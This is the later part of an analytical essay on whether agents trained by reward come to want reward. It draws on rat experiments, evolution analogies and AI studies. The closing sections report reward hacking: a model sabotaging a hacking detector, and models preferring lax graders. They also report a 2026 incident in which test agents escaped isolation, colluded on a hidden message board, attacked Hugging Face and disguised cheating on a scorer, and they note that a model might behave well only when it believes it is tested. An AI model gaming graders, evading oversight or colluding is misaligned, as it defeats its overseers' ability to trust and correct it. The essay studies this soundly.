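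So a moderately trained rat presses to get the food. But it might want the food only for the reward it expects from eating it. A rat that wanted only the reward would also press less once it expected none from the pellets, so devaluation alone can't show whether a rat wants the food itself or the reward.

Experiments on how rats discover that a food has lost its value come a little closer to answering this question. After a single bout of illness, rats often kept pressing a lever for sucrose until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, with half learning the reverse order. After one session with sucrose as the reward, half the rats got lithium immediately to make them ill. The other half got it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, the rats given lithium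 immediately did less of the second action, the one just before the drink, than the other rats, but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test did less of the first action as well.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He began to feel ill only as he came near the stalls. Like the rats, he was acting on a stored estimate of how good something was, and being sick had not yet lowered that estimate.

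Rescorla did find an effect after one illness, without the rats tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats could reach the food without first pushing a panel open, so the action he measured was closer to the food.

### A sudden need for salt

Sometimes an animal's motivation changes before it has tasted anything. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. The rats soon turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

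After at least 50 such pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state they had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third.

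When the salt solution did follow the lever later in the same session, the rats stuck out their tongues, as they do for pleasant tastes, about 40 times as often as before. Given free access to a weaker salt solution that night, they drank 20.67 ml on average, compared with 2.67 ml normally. Some days later, with their sodium back to normal, they were again reluctant to approach the lever.

This is a problem for any theory in which an animal acts only on stored reward. The rats' experience of the lever was entirely bad, so V(lever) should have been negative. Learning from prediction errors would have raised it only after the rats had tasted salt in their new state, and then only by degrees. Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction each time the animal meets it:

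Ṽ = (r + log κ) + γV(s′).

Here r is the stored reward and κ (kappa) depends on the body's present state. In the state in which the animal learned, κ = 1 and log κ = 0, so κ has no effect. As an invented example, suppose r = −1 and V(s′) = 0. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm of κ is about 3, and Ṽ rises from −1 to about 2.

The equation leaves out that the rat's brain must match its need to the particular taste a lever predicts. If κ applied equally to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have gone from 0 to 3, and the rats would have gnawed it too. Robinson and Berridge accept that this matching is needed, and say that the rats used a memory of saltiness itself, separate from their memory of how unpleasant it was.

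Twelve rats is a small sample, but older experiments are consistent with the result. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* mentions several in which rats that suddenly lacked salt sought out a bitter or sour drink that experimenters had once mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained any.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* makes reward depend on bodily need, so the same mouthful of salt is more rewarding when the animal is short of salt. This explains why salt tastes good to a deficient rat. To explain why the rat approaches the lever before tasting the salt, the theory must also assume that the rat foresees this increase in reward.

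Oddly, rats can do this for salt but not for sugar water. In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with both devices disconnected. The rats preferred the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

Steve Byrnes compares the two results in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. He thinks inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain rules such as "salt is good when the body lacks it". These circuits contain no information about levers and rely on the rest of the brain for predictions such as "salt is about to enter the mouth". Such predictions fade fast with a delay or distraction. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt came as it withdrew, while a rat working for sugar water had to walk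 to the dispenser and open a flap after pressing. In support, Byrnes cites rats that learned to press a lever while very hungry and were then tested when full. They pressed eagerly but did not go on to open the flap.

The salt rats' behaviour also falls short of pursuing a goal in the full sense. They were powerfully attracted to the lever, but biting it did not bring them salt, and during training the solution arrived whatever they did. The experiment gave them no choice of actions for obtaining salt.

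### Pressing for the signal

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into their own brains. The effect was strongest with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours and almost stopped whenever the experimenters turned the current off. Aryeh Routtenberg and J. Lindy later gave hungry rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

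An electrode affects many kinds of cell, so these experiments could not show which signal the rats were working for. Ilana Witten and colleagues (2011) made only the dopamine neurons of rats sensitive to light, and the rats worked for light that activated those neurons.

The starving rats come close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, since they reliably chose the signal over food. But they may not have been pursuing the signal as a goal. If the current imitates a positive reward prediction error (δ), each press strengthens the tendency to press, and a simple learner would come to choose the current over food without representing any goal. Turner expects this of his trash-collecting robot if it bumps into its reward button early in training, and every one of these rats had likewise felt the current before it began to work for it.

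The neuroscientist David Redish built a theory of addiction on this idea in 2004. With juice, the error δ shrinks to zero as V rises to match the reward. Redish proposed that an addictive drug adds an amount D to the error that no prediction can cancel, so δ never falls below D. If D = 0.2 and α = 0.5, every dose raises the drug's value by at least 0.1, without limit.

Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested a prediction of Redish's model in 2007. Animals normally learn little about a new cue if an older one already predicts the reward, because there is no prediction error left to learn from. Under Redish's model, cocaine always produces a surplus of error, so rats should learn about the new cue anyway. The researchers taught rats that a tone went with cocaine, then added a light, and the rats learned almost nothing about the light. The model is therefore wrong in at least this respect, though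 drugs could still distort the teaching signal in some other way.

### Wanting without liking

Addicts often report that they crave a drug more as they enjoy it less. Kent Berridge, who co-wrote the salt study, explains this by separating "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts. He measures liking in rats by their facial expressions, since they lick and protrude their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats no longer fed themselves, but they still showed normal pleasure at the taste of sugar. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces wanting but is not needed for liking or for learning about rewards.

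Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had already found the opposite mismatch in 1991. They stimulated rats' brains with electrodes of the kind that rats will work to switch on, placed where the current also made the rats eat. The rats ate more, but their faces showed no more pleasure in the food than usual and sometimes more disgust. If this is typical, Olds and Milner's rats may have felt a strong urge to press the lever again but little pleasure.

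The claim that dopamine isn't needed for learning has less support. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the test with an old cue and a new one, using sugar as the reward, and activated rats' dopamine neurons just as the predicted sugar arrived. The rats then did learn about the new cue, as expected if dopamine carries δ. Dopamine probably contributes to both learning and wanting, but it doesn't account for all wanting. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons responded to salt according to the animal's need for it, yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region closely tied to motivation, didn't affect salt appetite.

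If wanting and liking can separate, "the animal seeks reward" could mean that it seeks whatever it will like, whatever its brain now marks as wanted, or whatever produced positive prediction errors in the past. Robinson and Berridge apply this separation to addiction. If a change in brain state can make a rat want something it has only ever found disgusting, a similar change could make a person crave a drug far more than past pleasure would justify.

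In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that an addict's choices and a sensible person's choices depend on the same reward process. He argues that natural selection is too slow to guide an individual's choices, so reward has to, and that reward's link with fitness is "purely historic". On his account, an addiction differs from an ordinary goal in that the preference is temporary.

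One cause of temporary preferences is the way people and animals discount the future. Their choices often fit A/(1 + kt), where A is the size of a reward, t is the delay and k measures impatience. For example, a person with k = 1 per day might choose between a night's drinking, worth 4, and a good day two days later, worth 10, which the drinking would spoil. A week before the drinking, it is worth 4/8 = 0.5 and the good day 10/10 = 1, so the person plans to stay sober. When the evening arrives, the drinking is worth 4 and the good day 10/3 = 3.3, so the person now prefers to drink. With the constant discount factor γ, this preference would never reverse, because each extra day of delay shrinks both rewards by the same proportion.

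### Three readings of reward

One reading of these experiments is that the animal seeks reward. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, writes that influential theories in cognitive science describe something close to this, in which the decision-maker treats expected outcomes as incentives according to a reward function. On Turner's rival reading, reward trains the animal and need not be anything it wants.

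de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, defends a third, that reward is evidence about what is valuable. He compares it with sight. Light on the retina gives evidence of how far away a tree is, and the resulting perception is about the tree and not about the retina. In the same way, a reward signal gives evidence about what he calls basic value, a quantity that the mind represents and tries to maximise. He says this doesn't commit him to real values in the world. Someone might organise his whole life around holiness, and we could explain what he does even if nothing is holy.

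The practical difference is how an agent should treat a reward signal it knows is fake. Suppose a squirrel thinks a strange berry is equally likely to be good or worthless. Eating a good berry produces a reward signal 80% of the time, and eating a worthless one does so 20% of the time. After one signal, the odds that the berry is good are 80:20. But if the squirrel knew that an electrode was producing the signal regardless of the berry, the odds would stay at 50:50. De Font-Reaulx therefore holds that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence would not stimulate its own reward system, because it would be deliberately misleading itself. On this view, ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal is always accurate.

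The three readings lead to different expectations about the rats.

| | Reward is what the animal is after | Reward only trains the animal | Reward is evidence of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Food now causes illness** | Presses less once it expects less reward from the food | Presses as before, unless training gave it a desire for the food that illness can weaken | Presses less, because the illness is evidence against the food |
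| **The same, after long training** | Presses less | Keeps pressing | Presses less |
| **Cue for disgusting salt, when salt is needed** | Approaches only if it can foresee the new reward | Stays away until it has tasted the salt again | Approaches only if the need itself changes its estimate |
| **Lever that stimulates the brain** | Presses, and would still press if it understood the lever | Presses once the current has strengthened pressing | Presses, but would stop if it understood the lever |

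None of the readings fits every row. Moderately trained rats behave as the first and third predict, and overtrained rats behave as the second predicts. A defender of the first or third can reasonably say, given the frontal cortex experiment, that habits bypass the animal's values, but must then accept that reward also trains behaviour directly. The need to taste a food again fits the third reading quite well, since tasting supplies the missing evidence, but it fits the first equally well if the rat learns how rewarding a food is by eating it.

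The salt experiment is hard to explain under any of the three readings. Nothing the rats had experienced indicated that salt would become rewarding, so each reading has to add inborn knowledge that connects the need for salt with its taste. With that addition, the first and third readings can explain the result. The second also requires accepting that something other than past reward was guiding the rats.

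For the stimulating lever, the first and third readings make different predictions only if the animal understands where the signal comes from, and we can't give a rat that understanding. People, however, do understand what drugs do to them. Most people who have heard how good heroin feels still don't take it, which counts somewhat against the first reading, although fear of losing later rewards could also explain it. People who are addicted often know that the drug is misleading them and take it anyway, which counts against the third. De Font-Reaulx compares fake reward to an optical illusion that we can discount once we know its source. Many illusions persist after we know about them, so a craving might too, but then the theory describes what people value on reflection better than it predicts what they do.

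A reader of *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, an earlier forum essay with a similar thesis, imagined a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but avoids doing it because he doesn't endorse it. If such a person is possible, his values are not simply whatever his reward signal favours. But he would still have to resist the signal, which suggests that it motivates him whether or not he accepts it as evidence of what he values.

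The second reading explains drug addiction most easily. On this reading, addicts seek heroin because it has rewarded them many times, and people who have never taken it have no such history to make them seek it. But this doesn't explain why someone who has only heard about the pleasure would want to try it.

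## Whether the lesson from evolution carries over to AI trained by reward

The rats in these experiments learned within a single lifetime, whereas evolution took a very long time to produce the motives of people who care little about fitness. Anyone who draws a lesson for AI from nature has to decide which process training resembles, because the two suggest different things about what a trained system will want.

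### Two mappings

In the analogy between evolution and AI training, natural selection corresponds to training, fitness to reward, and the animal to the trained policy. Yudkowsky uses this analogy in a passage that Quintin Pope quotes in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as general as a person's). Yudkowsky writes that even hard training on an exact, simple criterion doesn't create a system that keeps pursuing that criterion in new conditions. His evidence is what he calls the only case we know about, that humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive fitness.

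The lifetime mapping compares an animal's internal reward to the reward in training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steve Byrnes sets out this mapping, with engineers in the place of evolution. He compares the human genome to the code that engineers write to train and run an agent, learning within a lifetime to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained agent. Pope also prefers this mapping. In a podcast interview, Filan (2023) introduced him as a leading researcher behind shard theory, which focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Turner uses the lifetime mapping in his pizza example and the other mapping in his reply about selection.

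Suppose developers train a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, yet most people give it little thought. If training by reward works similarly, the assistant could end up wanting things that have little to do with passing tests or writing working programs. Its developers might not notice until it had options it lacked in training, just as contraceptives gave people an option their ancestors lacked.

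The lifetime mapping predicts a closer match. Pope observes that people's values have much in common with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that having far more power would change that. By analogy, the assistant would probably care about working programs, tidy code and passing tests, and perhaps a little about reward itself.

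Neither mapping predicts an agent that simply maximises reward, but they differ over how far the agent's goals will be from reward. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate your reward circuits as strongly as possible but would also kill someone in your family. Most people wouldn't press it, so they don't maximise their internal reward. Pope adds that the human case does not show that giving AI the right goals will be easy.

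They also suggest different dangers. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* compares AI training with the way pain, food and social drives shape human motives. It warns that learning can fit an agent's motives to its reward so closely that the agent exploits every error in the reward. If human approval counted towards the reward, for example, the agent might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. On the evolution mapping, the worry is instead that an agent will care too little about what its trainers rewarded.

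### Reasons for preferring the lifetime mapping

Byrnes bases his preference on who designs the learning algorithm. Engineers wrote all the well-known ones themselves and used automated search only to adjust a few settings. He thinks there is a good reason for this, which is that automated search is best for making things that need little computation to run but are very complicated, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. The principles of a learning algorithm are fairly simple, but one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. A search that worked like evolution would need a run like that for every new candidate it tried.

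This argument is about how people will build AGI, and Byrnes says he has no idea whether his scenario makes AGI easier or harder to build safely. The argument also fits today's language models imperfectly. People did write the algorithms that train them, but a trained model, usually with fixed parameters, can pick up a new task from the text it is given. Byrnes grants that GPT-3, an early large language model, was a learning algorithm in this limited sense, though he doubts that such learning is enough for general intelligence. Someone who thinks it is enough could still compare training with evolution, and the model's learning from text with an animal's lifetime learning.

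Pope roughly estimated how much weight each kind of evidence should get in predicting how an AI's goals will relate to its training. He gave human learning about 60%, human evolution about 4%, and everything else, from economics to experiments on machine learning, about 36%. He later added that he had shifted a lot of weight to the experiments. One reason he gave for the original numbers was that billions of people have each acquired their own values, but the human species evolved only once. Those people have very similar brains, though, so they provide far fewer than billions of independent tests of how learners in general turn out.

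### Genes build a learner, and gradients change the policy

Pope's strongest argument is about what each process changes. Natural selection changes which genes are common. The genes specify a learner with certain reward circuits, and this learner then acquires values from its experience. If you already know a person's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings, then knowing how evolution produced them tells you nothing more about the person's values:

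P(values | learner, circuits, surroundings, evolution) = P(values | learner, circuits, surroundings).

A gradient update, such as the one in REINFORCE, changes the policy directly, so if a habit loses reward in one episode, the update can weaken it before the next. Natural selection can't adjust a squirrel's learned habits this way, because it acts only on genes, and the squirrel's offspring don't inherit what it learned.

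An animal's goals can diverge from fitness in two ways. Its internal reward may differ from fitness, and the animal may come to want something other than that reward. The familiar human examples mostly come from the first. People who use contraception are still responding to their reward circuits, which reward sex whether or not it produces children. An AI that learns directly from reward has no separate internal reward that could differ in this way, so human indifference to fitness probably exaggerates how far the AI's goals will be from its reward.

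The step does have a counterpart, but it comes before training. Developers want something, such as working software, and choose a reward they hope will lead to it, such as passing tests. Evolution likewise produced a reward for sweetness because sweet food used to help people survive. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, even an exhaustive search for the best internal reward led to something other than fitness. On the lifetime mapping, the taste for cookies is a warning about choosing the wrong reward, and that warning would still apply if the trained agent pursued its reward perfectly.

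Selection and gradient training are mathematically similar. In simplified models, small random mutations followed by selection move a population, on average, in roughly the direction that increases fitness fastest, much as gradient updates move a policy towards higher reward. But selection moves the population through the space of genes. It brings the genes closer to the best ones for building squirrels, and each squirrel still has to learn from whatever its circuits reward.

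*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) also rejects the common comparison of our ancestors' world to training and the modern world to deployment, when people use the trained system. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working.) The brain of a person born in a city today started learning from scratch there, not in the ancestral world, so ancestral and modern people are more like two separate training runs. Two runs in different surroundings would produce different behaviour even if each learner fitted its own reward perfectly.

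People learn a new policy in each generation, but they inherit their reward function. Selection shaped the human taste for sugar when sugar was scarce, and people still have that taste now that sugar is cheap. That change in conditions explains why the reward no longer serves fitness well, but it doesn't show a trained policy failing in a new environment.

Pope concludes that if the mechanism behind a change in human evolution does not apply to AI, forecasters shouldn't cite evolution at all. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other companies can learn almost nothing from these explosions. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this quite a leap, because the same standard would rule out most arguments by analogy. Pope's rule is reasonable when we have found the whole mechanism,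 but for human values it is hard to be sure that we have. Even if the rule holds, humans remain a counterexample to the claim that selection for X always produces an agent that wants X.

### Fitness was an unknown idea, and reward is not

Pope also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people want fitness, because none of our distant ancestors had that concept. Selection could not spread a goal that nobody had, however large its advantage would have been.

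He quotes a related point about information from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which van Merwijk had co-written. People see and taste food, so genes need only a short instruction to make them want it, and experience supplies the rest. But nothing early humans saw or felt would have revealed that DNA exists. To want to spread it, they would have needed an innate model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness, which would have taken far more genetic information.

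By contrast, developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining) and usually apply reinforcement learning only afterwards. The text includes discussions of exams, graders, cheating and reinforcement learning itself, so the model has learned about reward before it receives any.

This led Turner to revise his answer about the blue walls, in which he had seen no reason to single out thoughts about reward. In 2025 he added that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would make such thoughts possible so early in reinforcement learning. He now says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers determine the reward, "may well reinforce such thoughts!" He still regards whether they come to dominate as an empirical question.

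In the left-or-right example, an agent that pursued reward only once in 1,000 decisions got almost no push towards doing so more often. If, in one attempt out of ten, a pretrained model already considers what the grader wants and acts on it, the same formula gives a push about 90 times as strong. In nature, no animal pursued fitness as such, so there was no push towards pursuing it more often.

Pope argues that people lack the goal of fitness because their ancestors lacked the idea of it. He notes that people usually come to value things they can easily form ideas about, and a language model can surely form an idea of what the grader will accept just as easily. If Pope is right, the human case gives little reason to expect that language models won't want reward. This difference between evolution and training makes reward-seeking more likely than the analogy with evolution suggests, and it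 applies to Turner's argument as well as to Yudkowsky's.

### Frequent feedback and changing conditions

Pope estimates that a human brain updates itself at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update at the end of that generation, and until then nothing corrects a brain that is learning to want the wrong things. To repeat this, he says, AI developers would have to build a learner inside their training process, give it billions of times more resources than the process around it, and let it run without supervision. During ordinary training, developers can look at what the system does, change the reward and add new examples, and the process updates the policy throughout.

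Frequent feedback corrects a mistaken goal only if pursuing that goal sometimes earns the agent less reward. Suppose the coding assistant has come to aim for short programs, because short programs usually pass. If a short program fails in one of every 1,000 training tasks where a longer one would have passed, a million tasks give 1,000 chances to weaken the preference. If this never happens in training, there are no such chances, and the assistant is like Turner's agent whose goal was always the only red object.

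Feedback may also be less frequent than the number of updates suggests. An agent that works on a program for hours may get only one score, at the end. Until then, it plans, makes mistakes and revises its plans while its parameters stay fixed. This resembles the two-level arrangement in evolution, although the imbalance between the levels is far smaller.

After training, conditions could change either less or more for an AI than they did for humans. Developers can choose training tasks that resemble the intended use and retrain the system when its behaviour goes wrong, whereas natural selection has hardly begun to respond to contraceptives. But developers keep giving AI systems new tools and permissions, and a capable system can change its own circumstances, as people did when they invented ice cream. A person who moves to a new country also keeps learning there, while a model with fixed parameters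 can't change its goals through further reward.

### Agents that learned a proxy

Experiments on trained agents are more direct evidence than either analogy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, worth 10, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. After the agents became good at reaching it, the researchers put the coin in random places.

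The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as well as before, but they used these skills to reach a place that no longer brought any reward. Another experiment resembled Turner's example of the red object. Agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They tended to choose the gem, so the training had taught them to look for the colour and not the shape.

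*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result. It also found that quite a small change to the training could prevent the problem. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in the last 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere. This supports Pope's point that developers can choose the training data. But developers have to know which two things to separate, and this was easy in CoinRun because the experimenters had created the confusion themselves.

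CoinRun is an artificial example of what Turner described, in which training on reward produces a competent agent that pursues something else. The agent's behavior doesn't show whether it represented the end of the level as a goal or just had a strong tendency to run right, because both would look much the same. These agents had never read about rewards, so they are closer to our ancestors than to language models.

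An older series of experiments gave a different result. Between 2016 and 2018, Jane Wang, Matt Botvinick and colleagues trained networks with memory by simple reinforcement learning, and found that the networks kept learning after their parameters were fixed. In one task, the network chose between two actions, left and right. Each usually led to its own second stage but sometimes to the other one, and only the second stage brought reward. Suppose the network goes left, lands in the stage that normally follows right, and gets a reward. A learner that repeats rewarded actions will go left again, but one that understands the task will go right, because that is the more reliable way back to the reward. The trained networks tended to go right, although the algorithm that trained them only reinforced rewarded actions.

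This is the kind of inner planner that Gwern used in his reply to Turner. Unlike people, who mostly ignore fitness, Wang's networks adjusted their behaviour to get more of the reward that had trained them. They received that reward as an input at every step, and it was the only thing in the task worth pursuing. Human ancestors received no such signal of their fitness. This difference fits the idea that an agent is more likely to pursue the criterion it was selected for when it can observe that criterion.

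### Language models that exploit their graders

Language models can both read about reward and reason about how someone will score them. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which is getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks whose tests they knew were flawed. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways the training had never rewarded. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

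In another version, the model was told during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still exploited them, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The reward and the kind of cheating that earned it were the same in both versions, yet the resulting models treated people and tasks differently elsewhere. This is good evidence for Turner's view that you can't infer an agent's goals from its reward function, but weaker evidence about whether either model wanted reward. Sabotaging the detector might protect future rewards, but the model also cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and it is hard to see what reward that would bring.

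Mia Taylor and colleagues studied models' preferences about grading more directly in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They collected more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to suit a crude scoring rule, and trained models to imitate them. The models then cheated on new kinds of task. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and wrote reward functions that gave them high rewards when allowed to write their own. So a preference for easy grading can spread well beyond the tasks where a model learned it. But these models learned by copying examples, so the study doesn't show how often training on reward would create that preference.

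A much larger case occurred in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that several models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR (2026), which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another research organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

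The investigators could read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. Within hours of first exchanging messages, the agents had found a general way to get the answers they needed. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they put a lot of work into making the cheating look legitimate. They seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

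These agents formed beliefs about the scorer, looked for evidence and changed their methods, as an agent with a goal does. They were clearly doing more than repeating a trick that had worked before. Their goals seem to have included passing the test, or at least getting past the scorer, but it is less clear whether they wanted reward.

### Why exploiting a grader doesn't settle the question

An evaluation normally measures a model without changing its policy, so a test score is not necessarily a reward. If that was true of OpenAI's test, the agents had no reward to get. They may have pursued a good score because good scores had accompanied reward in training, as the squirrel pursued seed because seed had accompanied satiation.

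An agent might exploit a grader for reasons other than wanting reward. It might regard the scorer's definition of the task as the real assignment and want to complete it. It might have learned to persist until it gets past obstacles. Or it might have a habit of using loopholes because training rewarded this many times. If a wish for reward and a habit of using loopholes both make exploitation almost certain, observing exploitation hardly changes the relative odds of the two explanations.

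Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain by a desire for individual reward. Greenblatt reports that agents recruited other agents to end their own runs so that the group could learn how the scorer responded. An agent that cared only about its own score would not volunteer unless it thought its run was already lost. The volunteers might still have cared about other agents' scores, or about solving the problem of the scorer, which the group was by then working on together.

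The agents' written reasons rule out some possibilities but not all. "To learn how the scorer works" describes a step towards something else, and an agent may not write down, or know, what it ultimately wants. Asking a model directly is even less informative. A model that wanted high ratings would give whatever answer it expected raters to like, and a model that had merely copied such answers from its training might give the same one.

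Turner's definition of a reward optimizer suggests a better method. An experimenter would have to separate reward from the task and also from the grader's verdict, since reward usually follows the verdict. Suppose a coding agent can write either a working program or a fake that only looks as if it works, and that the agent understands and believes what the experimenter tells it about the scoring. Three experiments would distinguish the main possibilities.

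| | The grader rejects the working program and passes the fake; reward follows the verdict | The grader still passes only the fake, but reward now goes to the working program | As in the first experiment, but the usual way of faking no longer works and the agent must find a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants the task done** | Working program | Working program | Working program |
| **Wants the grader's approval** | Fake | Fake | Looks for a new fake |
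| **Wants reward** | Fake | Working program | Looks for a new fake |
| **Has a habit of faking** | Fake | Fake | Tries the old fake |

Only the agent that wants reward switches from the fake program to the working one when the reward moves. The third experiment distinguishes a wish for approval from a habit, much as making a food disgusting distinguished rats that pressed a lever for the food from rats that pressed it out of habit. Taylor and colleagues found that their models preferred ignorant graders, but this is the kind of result in the first column, so it can't show whether the models wanted reward or approval.

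Real agents may have a mixture of these motives, so an experimenter would need to vary the tasks and the sizes of the rewards. An agent might reliably choose reward when writing code but not when giving medical advice. The agent's parameters would have to stay fixed during the experiments, because otherwise its choices could reinforce one of the motives the experimenter was trying to detect.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the agent believe the set-up is real. A language model's training data may well include descriptions of experiments like these, and a model that wanted reward over the long term could choose the working program every time because it expected its developers to retrain it if it chose the fake. Its choices would then look the same as those of a model that wanted the task done. Experimenters studying rats didn't have this problem, because the rats didn't know they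 were being tested.
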